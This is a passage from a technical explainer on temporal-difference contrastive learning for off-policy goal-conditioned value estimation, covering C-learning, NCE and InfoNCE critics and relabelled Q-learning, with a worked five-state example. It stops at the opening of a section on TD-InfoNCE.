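# Temporal-difference contrastive learning for off-policy goal-conditioned value estimation

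## What is being estimated, and why does it matter which policy collected the data?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and observing what follows. Temporal-difference contrastive learning is a family of reinforcement learning methods that estimate how likely an agent is to reach a given state if it takes a certain action now and follows a certain policy (a rule for choosing actions) from then on. A robot arm that has to push a puck to a chosen spot can use these estimates to pick the action that makes the puck most likely to end up there. "Contrastive" means that the model learns the estimates by distinguishing states that followed a situation from states picked at random. "Temporal-difference" means that the model trains partly on its own predictions one step later. This lets it make estimates for one policy from data that a different policy collected, which is called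 off-policy estimation.

A state $s$ describes the agent and its surroundings at one moment, and an action $a$ is what the agent does there. The next state $s'$ is drawn from the environment's transition probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A goal-conditioned policy $\pi(a\mid s,g)$ also takes a goal state $g$ as input, so one network can be used for many goals. The target policy $\pi$ is the one whose future we want to predict. The behaviour policy $\beta$ collected the data, and in practice it is often a mixture of many policies.

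### The future-state distribution

"How likely is the agent to reach this state?" is an incomplete question until somebody says by when. The usual answer is to count every later moment, but to count near ones more, using a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Zheng, Salakhutdinov and Eysenbach (2023), in *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding*, write the result as

$$p^\pi(s_+\mid s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}\,p_t^\pi(s_+\mid s,a),$$

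where $p_t^\pi(s_+\mid s,a)$ is the probability of being in $s_+$ exactly $t$ steps after taking $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ thereafter. This is the future-state distribution, also known as the discounted state occupancy measure. The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}$ add up to one, so it is a proper probability distribution over states. With $\gamma=0.9$ the next state has weight 0.1, the one after it 0.09, and the average look-ahead is ten steps.

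Equivalently, if a trajectory stops at each step with probability $1-\gamma$, then $p^\pi$ is the distribution of the agent's state when it stops. The goal therefore has higher probability under $p^\pi$ the earlier the agent reaches it and the longer it stays there.

### A reward that is a density

The standard way to turn goal-reaching into a reinforcement learning problem is to give a reward of 1 whenever the state equals the goal and 0 otherwise. An action's value, or Q-value, is then the expected discounted sum of those rewards. This works with finitely many states, where the Q-value equals the future-state probability up to a constant factor.

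A reward given only for reaching the goal exactly breaks down when states are continuous and motion is noisy. The probability that a puck is at exactly a given position is zero, so every term in the discounted sum is zero, and so is the Q-value, for every action and policy. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2020) make this point in *C-Learning* and discuss the usual repairs. One is to give the reward anywhere within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the goal. The resulting value is meaningful (a scaled probability of landing in the ball), but it requires choosing $\epsilon$ and a distance measure, which is awkward if states are camera images. Another is hindsight relabelling, which treats a state the agent reached as though it had been the goal. Q-learning on relabelled data produces values above zero. If episodes end at the goal, though, those values lie between 0 and 1, whereas a probability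 density can be arbitrarily large. For example, any density on an interval of length one half must average 2. Relabelled Q-learning therefore doesn't estimate the density of future states.

The way out is to pay the agent in density. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward for goal $g$ as

$$r_g(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,p(s'=g\mid s,a),$$

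the density of landing on $g$ at the next step, times a constant. Now add up the discounted rewards. Averaging $p(s_{t+1}=g\mid s_t,a_t)$ over everywhere the agent might be at time $t$ gives the density of being at $g$ at time $t+1$, so

$$Q_g^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,p_{t+1}^\pi(g\mid s,a)=p^\pi(g\mid s,a).$$

The value of an action for a goal is the future-state density at that goal. The learning algorithm never has to compute the reward, which would require knowing the dynamics; the reward is there to prove that anyone who can estimate $p^\pi$ already has a value function. (Papers differ over where the count of time steps starts. Eysenbach and colleagues include $t=0$, the present state, in their occupancy measure, which multiplies the value of any goal other than the present state by $\gamma$. Nothing of substance hangs on it, but it can make numbers from two papers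 look inconsistent.)

### A five-state example

An example with five states (A, B, C, D and G) and discount $\gamma=0.9$ is enough to show what can go wrong, and we can compute all the right answers by hand.

From A, the action "short" leads to B and the action "long" leads to C. At B, "go" leads to G and "stray" leads to D. At C, the agent moves to G or D with probability 0.5 each, whatever action it takes. G and D are absorbing, so the agent never leaves them. The goal is G. At B, the behaviour policy $\beta$ chooses "go" 10% of the time, while the target policy $\pi$ always chooses "go".

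Suppose the agent takes "short" at A and then follows $\pi$. It is at B after one step, which has weight 0.1, and at G from the second step onwards, which has the remaining weight of 0.9. So "short" is worth 0.9. Under $\beta$, only a tenth of those futures end at G, so "short" is worth 0.09. "Long" is worth $0.9\times 0.5=0.45$ under both policies, because neither affects what happens at C.

The contrastive losses estimate the density ratio $p^\pi(s_+\mid s,a)/p(s_+)$ rather than these probabilities directly. The marginal $p(s_+)$ is the distribution from which comparison states are randomly drawn. For simplicity, let it be uniform, 0.2 for each state, so that each ratio is five times the probability.

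| Situation | Value for G under β | Density ratio under β | Value for G under π | Density ratio under π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "short" | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 4.50 |
| A, "long" | 0.45 | 2.25 | 0.45 | 2.25 |
| B, "go" | 1.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| B, "stray" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 |

The two policies disagree about one row only. That row decides which way to go at A.

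### Learning the ratio by comparing states

Fitting a density over future states is hard when states are images, because the density has to integrate to one over all possible images. A ratio of densities is easier to estimate because a classifier can learn it. Eysenbach and colleagues based their 2022 method, contrastive RL, on this observation. It is the standard example of Monte Carlo contrastive learning, which is called "Monte Carlo" because it learns from complete recorded futures.

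Training takes a state-action pair $(s_t,a_t)$ from a recorded trajectory and draws a time offset $H$ from a geometric distribution, so that $H=h$ has probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{h-1}$ for $h\ge 1$. The positive example is the state $H$ steps later in the same trajectory. The offset probabilities match the weights in the sum that defines the future-state distribution, so the positive is a sample from that distribution for whichever policy produced the trajectory. Negative examples come from the marginal. The 2022 implementation uses the positives of the other pairs in the batch as negatives, which requires no extra sampling.

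The model is a critic $f(s,a,s_+)$ whose score is high when $s_+$ is a plausible future state after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The critic is usually the inner product of two learned vectors, one computed from $s$ and $a$ and the other from $s_+$.

The NCE loss (noise-contrastive estimation) trains the critic to classify one state at a time as future or random. With $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, it maximises

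$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(f(s,a,s_+))+\log(1-\sigma(f(s,a,s_-)))\big],$$

where $s_+$ is a positive and $s_-$ a negative. To find the best critic, fix $(s,a)$ and look at a single candidate state $x$. It turns up as a positive at rate $p^\pi(x\mid s,a)$ and as a negative at rate $p(x)$. The best classifier therefore answers "future" with probability $p^\pi(x\mid s,a)/(p^\pi(x\mid s,a)+p(x))$, and solving for the score gives

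$$\exp f^*(s,a,x)=\frac{p^\pi(x\mid s,a)}{p(x)}.$$

In the example, with data from $\beta$, state G appears after "short" at rate 0.09 and among the negatives at rate 0.2. The best classifier therefore assigns "future" a probability of $0.09/0.29\approx 0.31$, which gives a score of $\log 0.45\approx -0.80$. For "long", the probability is about 0.69 and the score about 0.81. With $K$ negatives for each positive, every score falls by $\log K$. Ma and Collins (2018) build a correction for this into the classifier in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*. Neither the $\log K$ shift nor the marginal $p(g)$ affects the choice of action, because both are the same for every action. The action with the highest score for $g$ is therefore also the action with the highest value.

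The InfoNCE loss asks a different question. It shows the critic one positive $s^{(1)}$ among $N-1$ negatives and has it pick out the positive with a softmax, maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\exp f(s,a,s^{(1)})}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp f(s,a,s^{(i)})}\right].$$

Its best critic satisfies

$$\exp f^*(s,a,x)=\frac{p^\pi(x\mid s,a)}{p(x)\,c(s,a)},$$

where $c(s,a)$ can be any positive function at all. The reason is that a factor common to all $N$ candidates cancels in the softmax.

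This freedom doesn't change how two future states rank after the same action, but it can reverse the ranking of two actions. In the example, a perfect critic for $\pi$ has $\exp f$ at G equal to 4.5 after "short" and 2.25 after "long". Dividing all the exponentiated scores for "short" by 3 leaves the loss unchanged but lowers G's score after "short" to 1.5, so an agent that follows the critic takes "long".

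There are several remedies. Zheng and colleagues note that the average of $\exp f^*$ over the marginal is $1/c(s,a)$, so a batch of random states is enough to estimate the missing factor. Eysenbach and colleagues add a small penalty on the squared log-sum-exp of the scores in the InfoNCE version of contrastive RL, which pushes $c$ towards the same value for all state-action pairs. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2026) uses a "backward" softmax, taken over state-action pairs for a fixed goal. The free factor then depends only on the goal, so it cannot change the ranking of actions.

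NCE determines the ratio without any later correction, but Ma and Collins prove that its binary loss gives consistent estimates only if the model can represent the right normalising constant for every input. The ranking loss (their name for the InfoNCE type) doesn't have this requirement, but it leaves the absolute level of the ratio undetermined, so the level has to be set afterwards.

### What the recorded data can teach

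All of the formulas above use $p^\pi$ because they assume that the positives come from $\pi$. In a real replay buffer (the store of past experience that an agent trains on), the positives come from whichever policy was acting at the time. Monte Carlo contrastive learning therefore estimates $p^\beta$, where $\beta$ is the policy that collected the data. Eysenbach and colleagues call their NCE method on-policy because it estimates the Q-function only for that policy, although in practice they reuse each transition as often as off-policy algorithms do.

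In the example, this makes the critic rank the actions at A in the wrong order. It scores "long" five times as high as "short" (0.45 against 0.09), although "short" is twice as good under the target policy. More data from $\beta$ doesn't help. Even with ten million trajectories, the estimate for "short" only gets closer to 0.09, which is correct for $\beta$ but not for the target policy.

An agent that keeps collecting fresh data can partly correct this error. The critic is already correct at B, since "go" leads to G whatever the policy does afterwards. The improved policy will therefore choose "go" when G is the goal, so "short" will lead to G more often in later trajectories. Once more than half of the recorded continuations lead to G, "short" overtakes "long". But the agent has to keep trying "short" even though its critic rates "long" higher. With a fixed dataset, the agent can't collect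 these later trajectories. *OGBench* (2024), a benchmark for learning to reach goals from fixed datasets, accordingly classes contrastive RL as a "one-step" method, because it fits a value function to the recorded behaviour and improves on that behaviour once.

Even perfectly fresh data has a catch, because a goal-conditioned agent doesn't pursue the same goal in every episode. The buffer mixes episodes in which the agent had orders to reach different goals, and the critic receives no information about which orders were in force. What it learns is the average

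$$\int p^{\pi(\cdot\mid\cdot,g)}(s_+\mid s,a)\;p(g\mid s,a)\,dg,$$

where $p(g\mid s,a)$ is the probability that $g$ was the commanded goal, given that the agent was in $s$ and took $a$. Suppose the agent in the example has already learned to act perfectly: it takes "short" whether the command is G or D, and at B it picks whichever action leads to the commanded state. If half the episodes command each goal, then half of the trajectories through "short" end at G, and the averaged critic gives "short" a value of 0.45 for G. That is an exact tie with "long". The policy that produced the data reaches G with value 0.9 when told to.

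How much this averaging matters depends on the tasks. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) analysed the same averaging in imitation learning, where a policy copies past actions that led to an outcome. They concluded that averaging has no effect when tasks visit separate states, can reduce variance when tasks call for similar actions, and can hurt when tasks share states but need different actions there. Their result concerns imitation rather than contrastive critics, but B is a shared state of this last kind, and it causes the tie at A.

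The 2022 account of contrastive RL also needs correcting where it states that the average over goals is the future-state distribution of a single averaged policy, the one that picks each action as often as the buffer does in that state. This holds for how often each state occurs overall, but not in general for what follows a particular state, as Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) proved with a small counterexample in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*. Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* that Monte Carlo samples estimate a mixture of the separate policies' futures, which generally differs from the future of the averaged policy.

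The five-state example also shows the difference if every episode aiming for G starts at B and every episode that takes "short" from A aims for D. If one visit in ten to B belongs to an episode aiming for G, the averaged policy still chooses "go" 10% of the time, and its value for "short" is still 0.09. But no recorded trajectory runs from A through B to G, so the Monte Carlo estimate is 0. This estimate is the value of the "behaviour policy" only if that term means the actual mixture of policies, each followed to the end of its own trajectory.

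Early termination is another, easily overlooked way that data collection affects the value estimate. If a robot falls over and the episode ends, the geometric offset can only pick states from before the fall, and the standard procedure rescales their weights to add up to one. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) show in *Arrive and Survive* that this rescaling inflates values by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma^L)$ for a trajectory with $L$ valid future states. For example, if an agent touches the goal on its next step and crashes immediately afterwards, its true value with $\gamma=0.9$ is 0.1, but the rescaled positives give it a value of 1.

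The other concerns what the data collector could see. Huang, Bo and Zhang (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, describe a corridor beside lava in which an expert feels the wind and walks forward only when it is favourable. The recordings do not include the wind. Walking forward nearly always leads to the goal in this data, so the critic overvalues it for a learner that cannot feel the wind and would walk forward regardless. Changing the target policy inside the loss wouldn't fix this, because the recorded next states are unrepresentative of what the action does.

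The mistake at A in the original example is easier to fix, because the data there are sound and only the continuation is wrong. One could keep the Monte Carlo loss and weight each trajectory by how much more likely $\pi$ was than $\beta$ to take the recorded actions. Every trajectory through "go" would then count ten times and every trajectory through "stray" not at all, and the estimate for "short" would be 0.9. This is tolerable with one decision, but with five such decisions in a row, only one trajectory in 100,000 would have a nonzero weight, and that weight would be 100,000. Zheng and colleagues mention high variance as the usual objection to this approach.

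But the buffer already contains everything needed to value "short" correctly. It records that "short" leads to B and that "go" leads from B to G, and the critic's score for "go" at B is right even under $\beta$. The Monte Carlo loss has no way to carry that score back one step to A. Bootstrapping does this by using the action that $\pi$ would choose at B instead of the recorded one.

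## How does C-learning turn classification of future states into a bootstrapped update?

An agent that takes "short" at A can get to G only by way of B, so its chance of reaching G depends on its chance from B. The same reasoning works for every state and every policy. Split the first term, $t=1$, off the sum that defines the future-state distribution. The remaining terms make up the same sum started one step later, multiplied by $\gamma$:

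$$p^\pi(x\mid s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,p(s'=x\mid s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[p^\pi(x\mid s',a')\big].$$

Here $x$ is any possible future state, and the average $\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}$ runs over the next states $s'$ that the environment produces and the next actions $a'$ that $\pi$ chooses there.

Under random stopping, the trajectory stops at the next state with probability $1-\gamma$ and otherwise continues from there as though it had just begun. For "short" followed by $\pi$, the recursion gives $0.1\times 0+0.9\times 1=0.9$, the same value as before.

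What makes the recursion useful off-policy is where $\pi$ appears in it. The next state depends only on the environment and on the action $a$, so a recorded transition $(s,a,s')$ is good evidence whichever policy chose $a$. The target policy enters only through the next action $a'$, and that action doesn't have to come from the data, because an algorithm can simply query $\pi$ at $s'$. C-learning, which Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses this recursion to train the classifier that separates future states from random ones. (The name is ambiguous: Naderian, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues (2021), in *C-Learning: Horizon-Aware Cumulative Accessibility Estimation*, gave it to a different method, which estimates whether an agent can reach a goal within a given number of steps.)

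### From the recursion to a loss

Write $C(s,a,x)=\sigma(f(s,a,x))$ for the probability, according to the classifier, that $x$ is a future state rather than a random one. The part of the NCE loss that deals with positives is the average of $\log C(s,a,x)$ over states $x$ from $p^\pi(\cdot\mid s,a)$. Substituting the recursion splits that average in two:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\log C(s,a,s')\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p^\pi(\cdot\mid s',a')}\big[\log C(s,a,x)\big].$$

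The data contain the next states needed for the first part. The second part requires states that $\pi$ would visit after $s'$ and $a'$, which the data don't contain if $\pi$ was never used to collect data.

Importance sampling gets round this. It replaces an average over one distribution with a weighted average over another. For any function $h$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p^\pi(\cdot\mid s',a')}[h(x)]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x)}\left[\frac{p^\pi(x\mid s',a')}{p(x)}\,h(x)\right],$$

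provided that the marginal gives some probability to every state that $\pi$ might reach. Random states are easy to get. The weight looks harder, but it is the density ratio at the next state and action, which is exactly what the classifier estimates:

$$w(s',a',x)=\frac{C(s',a',x)}{1-C(s',a',x)}=\exp f(s',a',x).$$

So the classifier's output at $(s',a')$ supplies the weights for its own training at $(s,a)$. This is the bootstrapping. The full objective, which training maximises, is

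$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(1-\gamma)\log C(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\lfloor w(s',a',x)\rfloor_{\mathrm{sg}}\,\log C(s,a,x)+\log\big(1-C(s,a,x)\big)\Big],$$

where $(s,a,s')$ comes from the dataset, $a'$ from $\pi(\cdot\mid s')$ and $x$ from the marginal.

The random state $x$ appears twice with opposite labels, as a negative with weight 1 and as a positive with weight $\gamma w$. These two terms alone would bring the classifier's odds to $\gamma w$ to 1. Take the transition from A by "short" to B, with "go" as the next action, and suppose the classifier is already correct at B, so that $w=5$ for G. When G is the random state, it counts as a positive with weight 4.5 and as a negative with weight 1, so the classifier settles at odds of 4.5 to 1, which is the true density ratio. D has $w=0$ and counts only as a negative. B is the next state, so it is a positive with weight 0.1 every time this transition comes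 up and a random negative one time in five, which gives a ratio of $0.1/0.2=0.5$. Multiplying the ratios by the marginal of 0.2 gives future-state probabilities of 0.9 for G and 0.1 for B, which add up to one.

The brackets marked "sg" stand for stop-gradient, so the update treats $w$ as a constant. Without them, training could raise the objective just by shrinking $w$, because $\log C$ is negative. That would push down the estimates at $s'$ regardless of which states follow $s'$.

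The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw a recorded transition $(s,a,s')$ and, separately, a random state $x$.
2. Draw a next action $a'$ from the target policy at $s'$.
3. Compute $w$ from the classifier at $(s',a',x)$ and hold it fixed.
4. Take a gradient step that raises the three-term objective.

None of these steps needs a whole trajectory. A heap of shuffled transitions would do just as well.

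The released implementation adds some machinery. Google Research's *c_learning_agent.py* (2024) trains two classifiers, keeps a target network for each, and computes $w$ from the smaller of the two target networks' predictions. It also caps $w$, to keep training stable. And it merges the two terms for the random state into a single cross-entropy loss with the soft label

$$y=\frac{\gamma w}{1+\gamma w}$$

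and the weight $1+\gamma w$, which is the same thing algebraically. For G in the example, the label is $4.5/5.5\approx 0.82$ and the weight 5.5.

The paper contains a few slips. Its definition of the future-state density weights a state $\Delta$ steps ahead by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{\Delta}$, starting at $\Delta=1$. Those weights sum to $\gamma$ rather than 1, and the recursion requires $\gamma^{\Delta-1}$. The printed algorithms also subtract the gradient of an objective that should be maximized, though the sample code in the appendix has the correct sign.

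### Why solving the loss is a Bellman backup

Freeze the weights at their current values, fix $(s,a)$ and look at one candidate state $x$. It turns up as the next state at rate $p(s'=x\mid s,a)$ and as a random state at rate $p(x)$. The total weight on the label "future" is therefore $(1-\gamma)\,p(s'=x\mid s,a)+\gamma\,p(x)\,\mathbb{E}[w(s',a',x)]$, and the total weight on "random" is $p(x)$. The best odds are the quotient of the two. Writing $r=C/(1-C)$ for the estimated ratio,

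$$r_{\text{new}}(s,a,x)=(1-\gamma)\,\frac{p(s'=x\mid s,a)}{p(x)}+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[r_{\text{old}}(s',a',x)\big].$$

This is a Bellman backup, the basic update of value-based reinforcement learning, which sets the new value of an action to its immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the old value of what comes next. The reward here is the density reward from the previous section divided by the marginal.

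Eysenbach and colleagues point out that one could estimate this reward by training a separate classifier to distinguish next states from random states. The classifier's odds would estimate $p(s'=x\mid s,a)/p(x)$, which could then be used as the reward in ordinary Q-learning. C-learning replaces these two steps with the training of a single classifier.

Repeated backups converge because each one shrinks errors. If two tables of estimates differ by at most $\delta$ in any entry, then after a backup they differ by at most $\gamma\delta$, because the reward terms are identical and cancel, and averaging over $s'$ and $a'$ cannot widen a gap. The true density ratio doesn't change under the backup (this is just the recursion divided by $p(x)$), so each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, from any starting point. The paper's proof is slightly different. It shows that the average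 label for each triple $(s,a,x)$ produces this same update, then applies a standard convergence theorem for Q-learning. Off-policy C-learning therefore converges to the best possible classifier, and hence to the true future-state distribution of $\pi$.

The theorem assumes a table with a separate entry for every combination of $s$, $a$ and $x$, and a fixed target policy. It also needs coverage, which the paper leaves implicit. The random states have to include every state that $\pi$ might reach, and the transitions have to include every action that $\pi$ would take in those states. Bootstrapping can only combine recorded transitions, so if $\beta$ had never tried "go" at B, no transition would train that entry, and "short" would inherit 0.9 times its initial value.

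In practice, training takes small gradient steps instead of minimizing the loss exactly. With a table, both methods have the same fixed point, because the gradient for an entry is zero only when its ratio equals its own backup. This argument fails for a neural network, because a step that improves one estimate also changes others, including those used to compute the weights.

### The example, starting from zero

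Suppose every ratio in the five-state example starts at zero, and each round minimizes the loss exactly for all state-action pairs at once. The target policy and dataset are the same as before.

At B, "go" leads to G, where the agent stays. Each backup adds a reward of $0.1/0.2=0.5$ to 0.9 times the previous ratio at G, and G has the same recursion as "go". After $k$ rounds both have reached $5(1-0.9^k)$. "Short" gets no reward for G, because its next state is B, so its ratio is 0.9 times the ratio that "go" had one round earlier:

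$$r_k(\text{A, short, G})=0.9\times 5\,(1-0.9^{k-1})=4.5\,(1-0.9^{k-1}).$$

At C, half of the transitions lead to G, so every number there is half as large.

| Estimated ratio for G | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, "go" | 0.500 | 0.950 | 2.048 | 3.257 | 4.974 | 5 |
| A, "short" | 0 | 0.450 | 1.548 | 2.757 | 4.474 | 4.5 |
| C | 0.250 | 0.475 | 1.024 | 1.628 | 2.487 | 2.5 |
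| A, "long" | 0 | 0.225 | 0.774 | 1.378 | 2.237 | 2.25 |

From the second round on, the ratio for "short" is twice the ratio for "long", which is correct. The ratio for "short" converges to 4.5, whereas Monte Carlo contrastive learning gave 0.45 from the same data. (The 0.45 in the second round is a coincidence.) The recorded transitions from B to D still train the entry for "stray", but the backup for "short" doesn't use that entry because $\pi$ wouldn't choose "stray". If the next action came from $\beta$ instead, the ratio would converge to 0.45 under the same loss.

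The estimates rise slowly because they start at zero and, after $k$ rounds, account for only the first $k$ steps of the future. Bringing "short" within 1% of its limit takes 45 rounds with $\gamma=0.9$ and would take 460 with $\gamma=0.99$. Monte Carlo learning avoids this delay because one recorded trajectory contains the distant future of the policy that produced it.

### Pursuing a commanded goal

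So far the target policy has been a single fixed rule. A goal-conditioned policy $\pi(a\mid s,g)$ is really a whole family of policies, one per goal, and each has its own future-state distribution. A fully general classifier would need four inputs: $s$, $a$, the commanded goal $g$ and the state $x$ whose probability is in question. To choose actions, though, an agent only needs to know how likely it is to reach $g$ when $g$ is also what it is trying to reach. C-learning therefore uses one input for both roles. The loss keeps its three terms, and the only change is that the next action comes from the policy commanded to reach the random state, $a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s',g=x)$. At its best the critic then satisfies

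$$\exp f^*(s,a,g)=\frac{p^{\pi(\cdot\mid\cdot,g)}(g\mid s,a)}{p(g)}.$$

This shortcut loses nothing, because the backup for goal $x$ at $(s,a)$ refers only to goal $x$ at $(s',a')$, so it never uses combinations in which the commanded goal and the queried state differ. The next-state term needs no adjustment either, because the next state $s'$ depends on the action the agent has already taken, not on the goal it is pursuing.

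The resulting reaching probabilities belong to different policies, so they no longer form one distribution and need not sum to 1. In the example, after "short", a policy that acts perfectly reaches G with value 0.9 when commanded to G and D with value 0.9 when commanded to D, and it passes through B with value 0.1, for a total of 1.9. The tie in the previous section came from averaging over commands, so using the commanded policy also breaks it.

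Eysenbach and colleagues note in their 2022 paper on contrastive RL that bootstrapping takes more computation than the Monte Carlo loss. The bootstrapped term requires a separate action $a'$ for every pair of next state and goal, so it can't reuse the rest of the batch as efficiently.

The policy learns by choosing actions that the classifier scores highly for the commanded goal:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{s,\,g,\;a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s,g)}\big[\log C(s,a,g)\big].$$

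Since $C$ rises with the density ratio, the best action under this objective is the one with the highest future-state density at $g$. As the agent collects new data, the marginal drifts, which changes the classifier's target but not the best action. The logarithm seems to matter little. Google Research's code omits it by default, with a comment that no difference was observed. The goal can be part of a state, such as the position of a puck. The classifier then receives only those coordinates as the goal and estimates the density over them.

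Alternating the two updates improves the policy more than once from the same data. Suppose the initial policy behaves like $\beta$ at B when commanded to G. Its classifier ranks "long" above "short" at A (2.25 against 0.45) and "go" above "stray" at B (5 against 0), so the improved policy takes "long" at A and "go" at B. Evaluating that policy on the same dataset raises "short" to 4.5, and the next improvement switches to "short". With a Monte Carlo critic on a fixed dataset, the policy stops improving after the first update. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, with accurate estimates, acting greedily never makes the policy worse at reaching its goals, and that in the tabular case the alternation converges to the optimal goal-reaching policy.

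### How it differs from Q-learning with relabelled goals

C-learning looks a lot like a much older recipe. Q-learning with hindsight relabelling also replaces the goals in recorded transitions, sometimes with the next state (so that the transition counts as a success) and sometimes with a random state, and it also bootstraps from $\pi$'s next action. Let $\lambda$ be the fraction of random goals and $\mathrm{CE}(q,y)$ the cross-entropy between a prediction $q$ and a label $y$. The two losses, both to be minimised, are

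$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(Q(s,a,s'),1\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(Q(s,a,x),\,\gamma Q'\big),$$

$$\text{C-learning:}\quad(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(C(s,a,s'),1\big)+(1+\gamma w)\,\mathrm{CE}\Big(C(s,a,x),\,\frac{\gamma C'}{1-(1-\gamma)C'}\Big),$$

where $Q'$ and $C'$ are the predictions at $(s',a',x)$. The C-learning target is the soft label $\gamma w/(1+\gamma w)$ rewritten in terms of $C'$. It doesn't depend on the choice of cross-entropy, as squared error leads to the same label.

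One difference is that Q-learning multiplies the predicted probability by $\gamma$, while C-learning multiplies the odds. This hardly matters for unlikely states. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a prediction of 0.01, both targets are about 0.009. With a prediction of 0.99, C-learning reduces the odds from 99 to 89, while Q-learning's target of 0.891 corresponds to odds of only 8.2. If one reads Q-values as classifier outputs, Q-learning should therefore underestimate the density of future states, most severely for states much more likely than chance. This is the first of two hypotheses that Eysenbach and colleagues drew from the comparison.

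The other difference is how much each kind of goal counts. C-learning has no free parameter here: next states have weight $1-\gamma$ and random states $1+\gamma w$. The weight $w$ varies from state to state, but it is a density ratio, so its average over the marginal is one. Putting $w=1$ and matching the proportions to $1-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ gives

$$\lambda=\frac{1+\gamma}{(1-\gamma)+(1+\gamma)}=\frac{1+\gamma}{2}.$$

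The second hypothesis is that Q-learning predicts future states best at this relabelling ratio, which is 0.95 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.995 for $\gamma=0.99$. Earlier work had found that performance was sensitive to the ratio and tuned it by hand.

The five-state example, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=0.95$, shows the effect of both differences. Q-learning's fixed point is the weighted average of its targets. For "go" at B, goal G appears as the next state with weight 0.05 and target 1, and as a random goal with weight $0.95\times 0.2=0.19$ and target $0.9\,Q$. The second target is $0.9\,Q$ because G leads back to itself and has the same value. Solving for $Q$ gives 0.725, and working backwards gives the other values.

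| Situation, goal G | Q-value after relabelling | Ratio implied by the Q-value | True ratio under π |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, "go" | 0.725 | 2.63 | 5 |
| A, "short" | 0.652 | 1.88 | 4.5 |
| C | 0.404 | 0.68 | 2.5 |
| A, "long" | 0.364 | 0.57 | 2.25 |

Q-learning prefers "short", as it should, because it too bootstraps from the action that $\pi$ would take at B. But its ratios are all too low, and not by a common factor: "short" comes out 3.3 times as good as "long" instead of twice as good. The future-state probabilities that it implies after "short" add up to 0.43. The paper's appendix makes a similar argument with a state that only leads back to itself, but its algebra goes wrong there, and it concludes that the Q-value exceeds 1, which is impossible when no target does. The correct value for $n$ equally common states is

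$$Q=\frac{1-\lambda}{(1-\lambda)+(1-\gamma)\lambda/n}.$$

The correction doesn't change the example's conclusion. The true probability of staying put is always 1, whereas the Q-value depends on $\gamma$, $\lambda$ and the number of states.

The 2020 tests of the two hypotheses used a 5-by-5 gridworld in which the agent observes its cell plus random noise. The noise makes the observations continuous, but the true density is still easy to compute. The data were 100 trajectories of 100 steps from a randomly generated policy, and the task was to predict that same policy's future. To test for underestimation, the researchers summed each method's predicted density over all states. C-learning's predictions summed to one, while Q-learning's consistently summed to less, especially at large $\lambda$. However, this comparison used the Monte Carlo version of C-learning, so it confirms that Q-learning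 underestimates but does not test whether the bootstrapped loss avoids the problem.

To test the relabelling ratio $\lambda$, the researchers trained Q-learning at a range of values, with five random seeds each, and measured the distance between the predicted and true distributions. Values that were too high or too low did worse than a uniform guess. The best value was close to $(1+\gamma)/2$ across a range of discounts. (One sentence in the paper gives the formula as $(1-\gamma)/2$, which is a typo.) C-learning had a lower error than Q-learning even at Q-learning's best ratio. The researchers rescaled every prediction to sum to one before measuring the error, so a density with the right shape scores well even if it is too low overall. That explains how Q-learning could do best at the large values of $\lambda$ where its predictions summed to well under one before rescaling.

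This is decent evidence for the rule, but it comes from a small environment and on-policy data. The only check on a control task used a simulated two-dimensional maze. Choosing the ratio well there cut the final distance to the goal by as much as half, and the formula gave a good estimate of the best ratio.

The rule doesn't seem to have replaced hand-tuning. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws 30% of its goals from random states, 50% from later states of the same trajectory and 20% from the current state. *Geometric Time Score Estimators* (2026) also samples goals from a preset mixture that includes later states and random ones. Strictly speaking, the rule doesn't cover these mixtures, because it divides goals only between random states and the immediate next state.

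## How does TD-InfoNCE do the same with a softmax over a batch?

C-learning bootstraps the NCE loss, which trains the critic to classify one state at a time. Most modern contrastive models in other fields use the InfoNCE loss, which trains them to pick the true match out of a batch, and they tend to perform better with it. Zheng and colleagues expected InfoNCE to improve the prediction of future states too. Their method, TD-InfoNCE, bootstraps this loss and was published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024.

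Like C-learning, the derivation uses the recursion to split the loss, then replaces the states that $\pi$ would have visited with reweighted random ones. But InfoNCE leaves a factor $c(s,a)$ undetermined, which causes problems both in the importance weights and in comparing actions for the policy.

### Splitting the loss

Let $x_1,\dots,x_N$ be a batch of candidate states, and write the critic's softmax probability for candidate $j$ as

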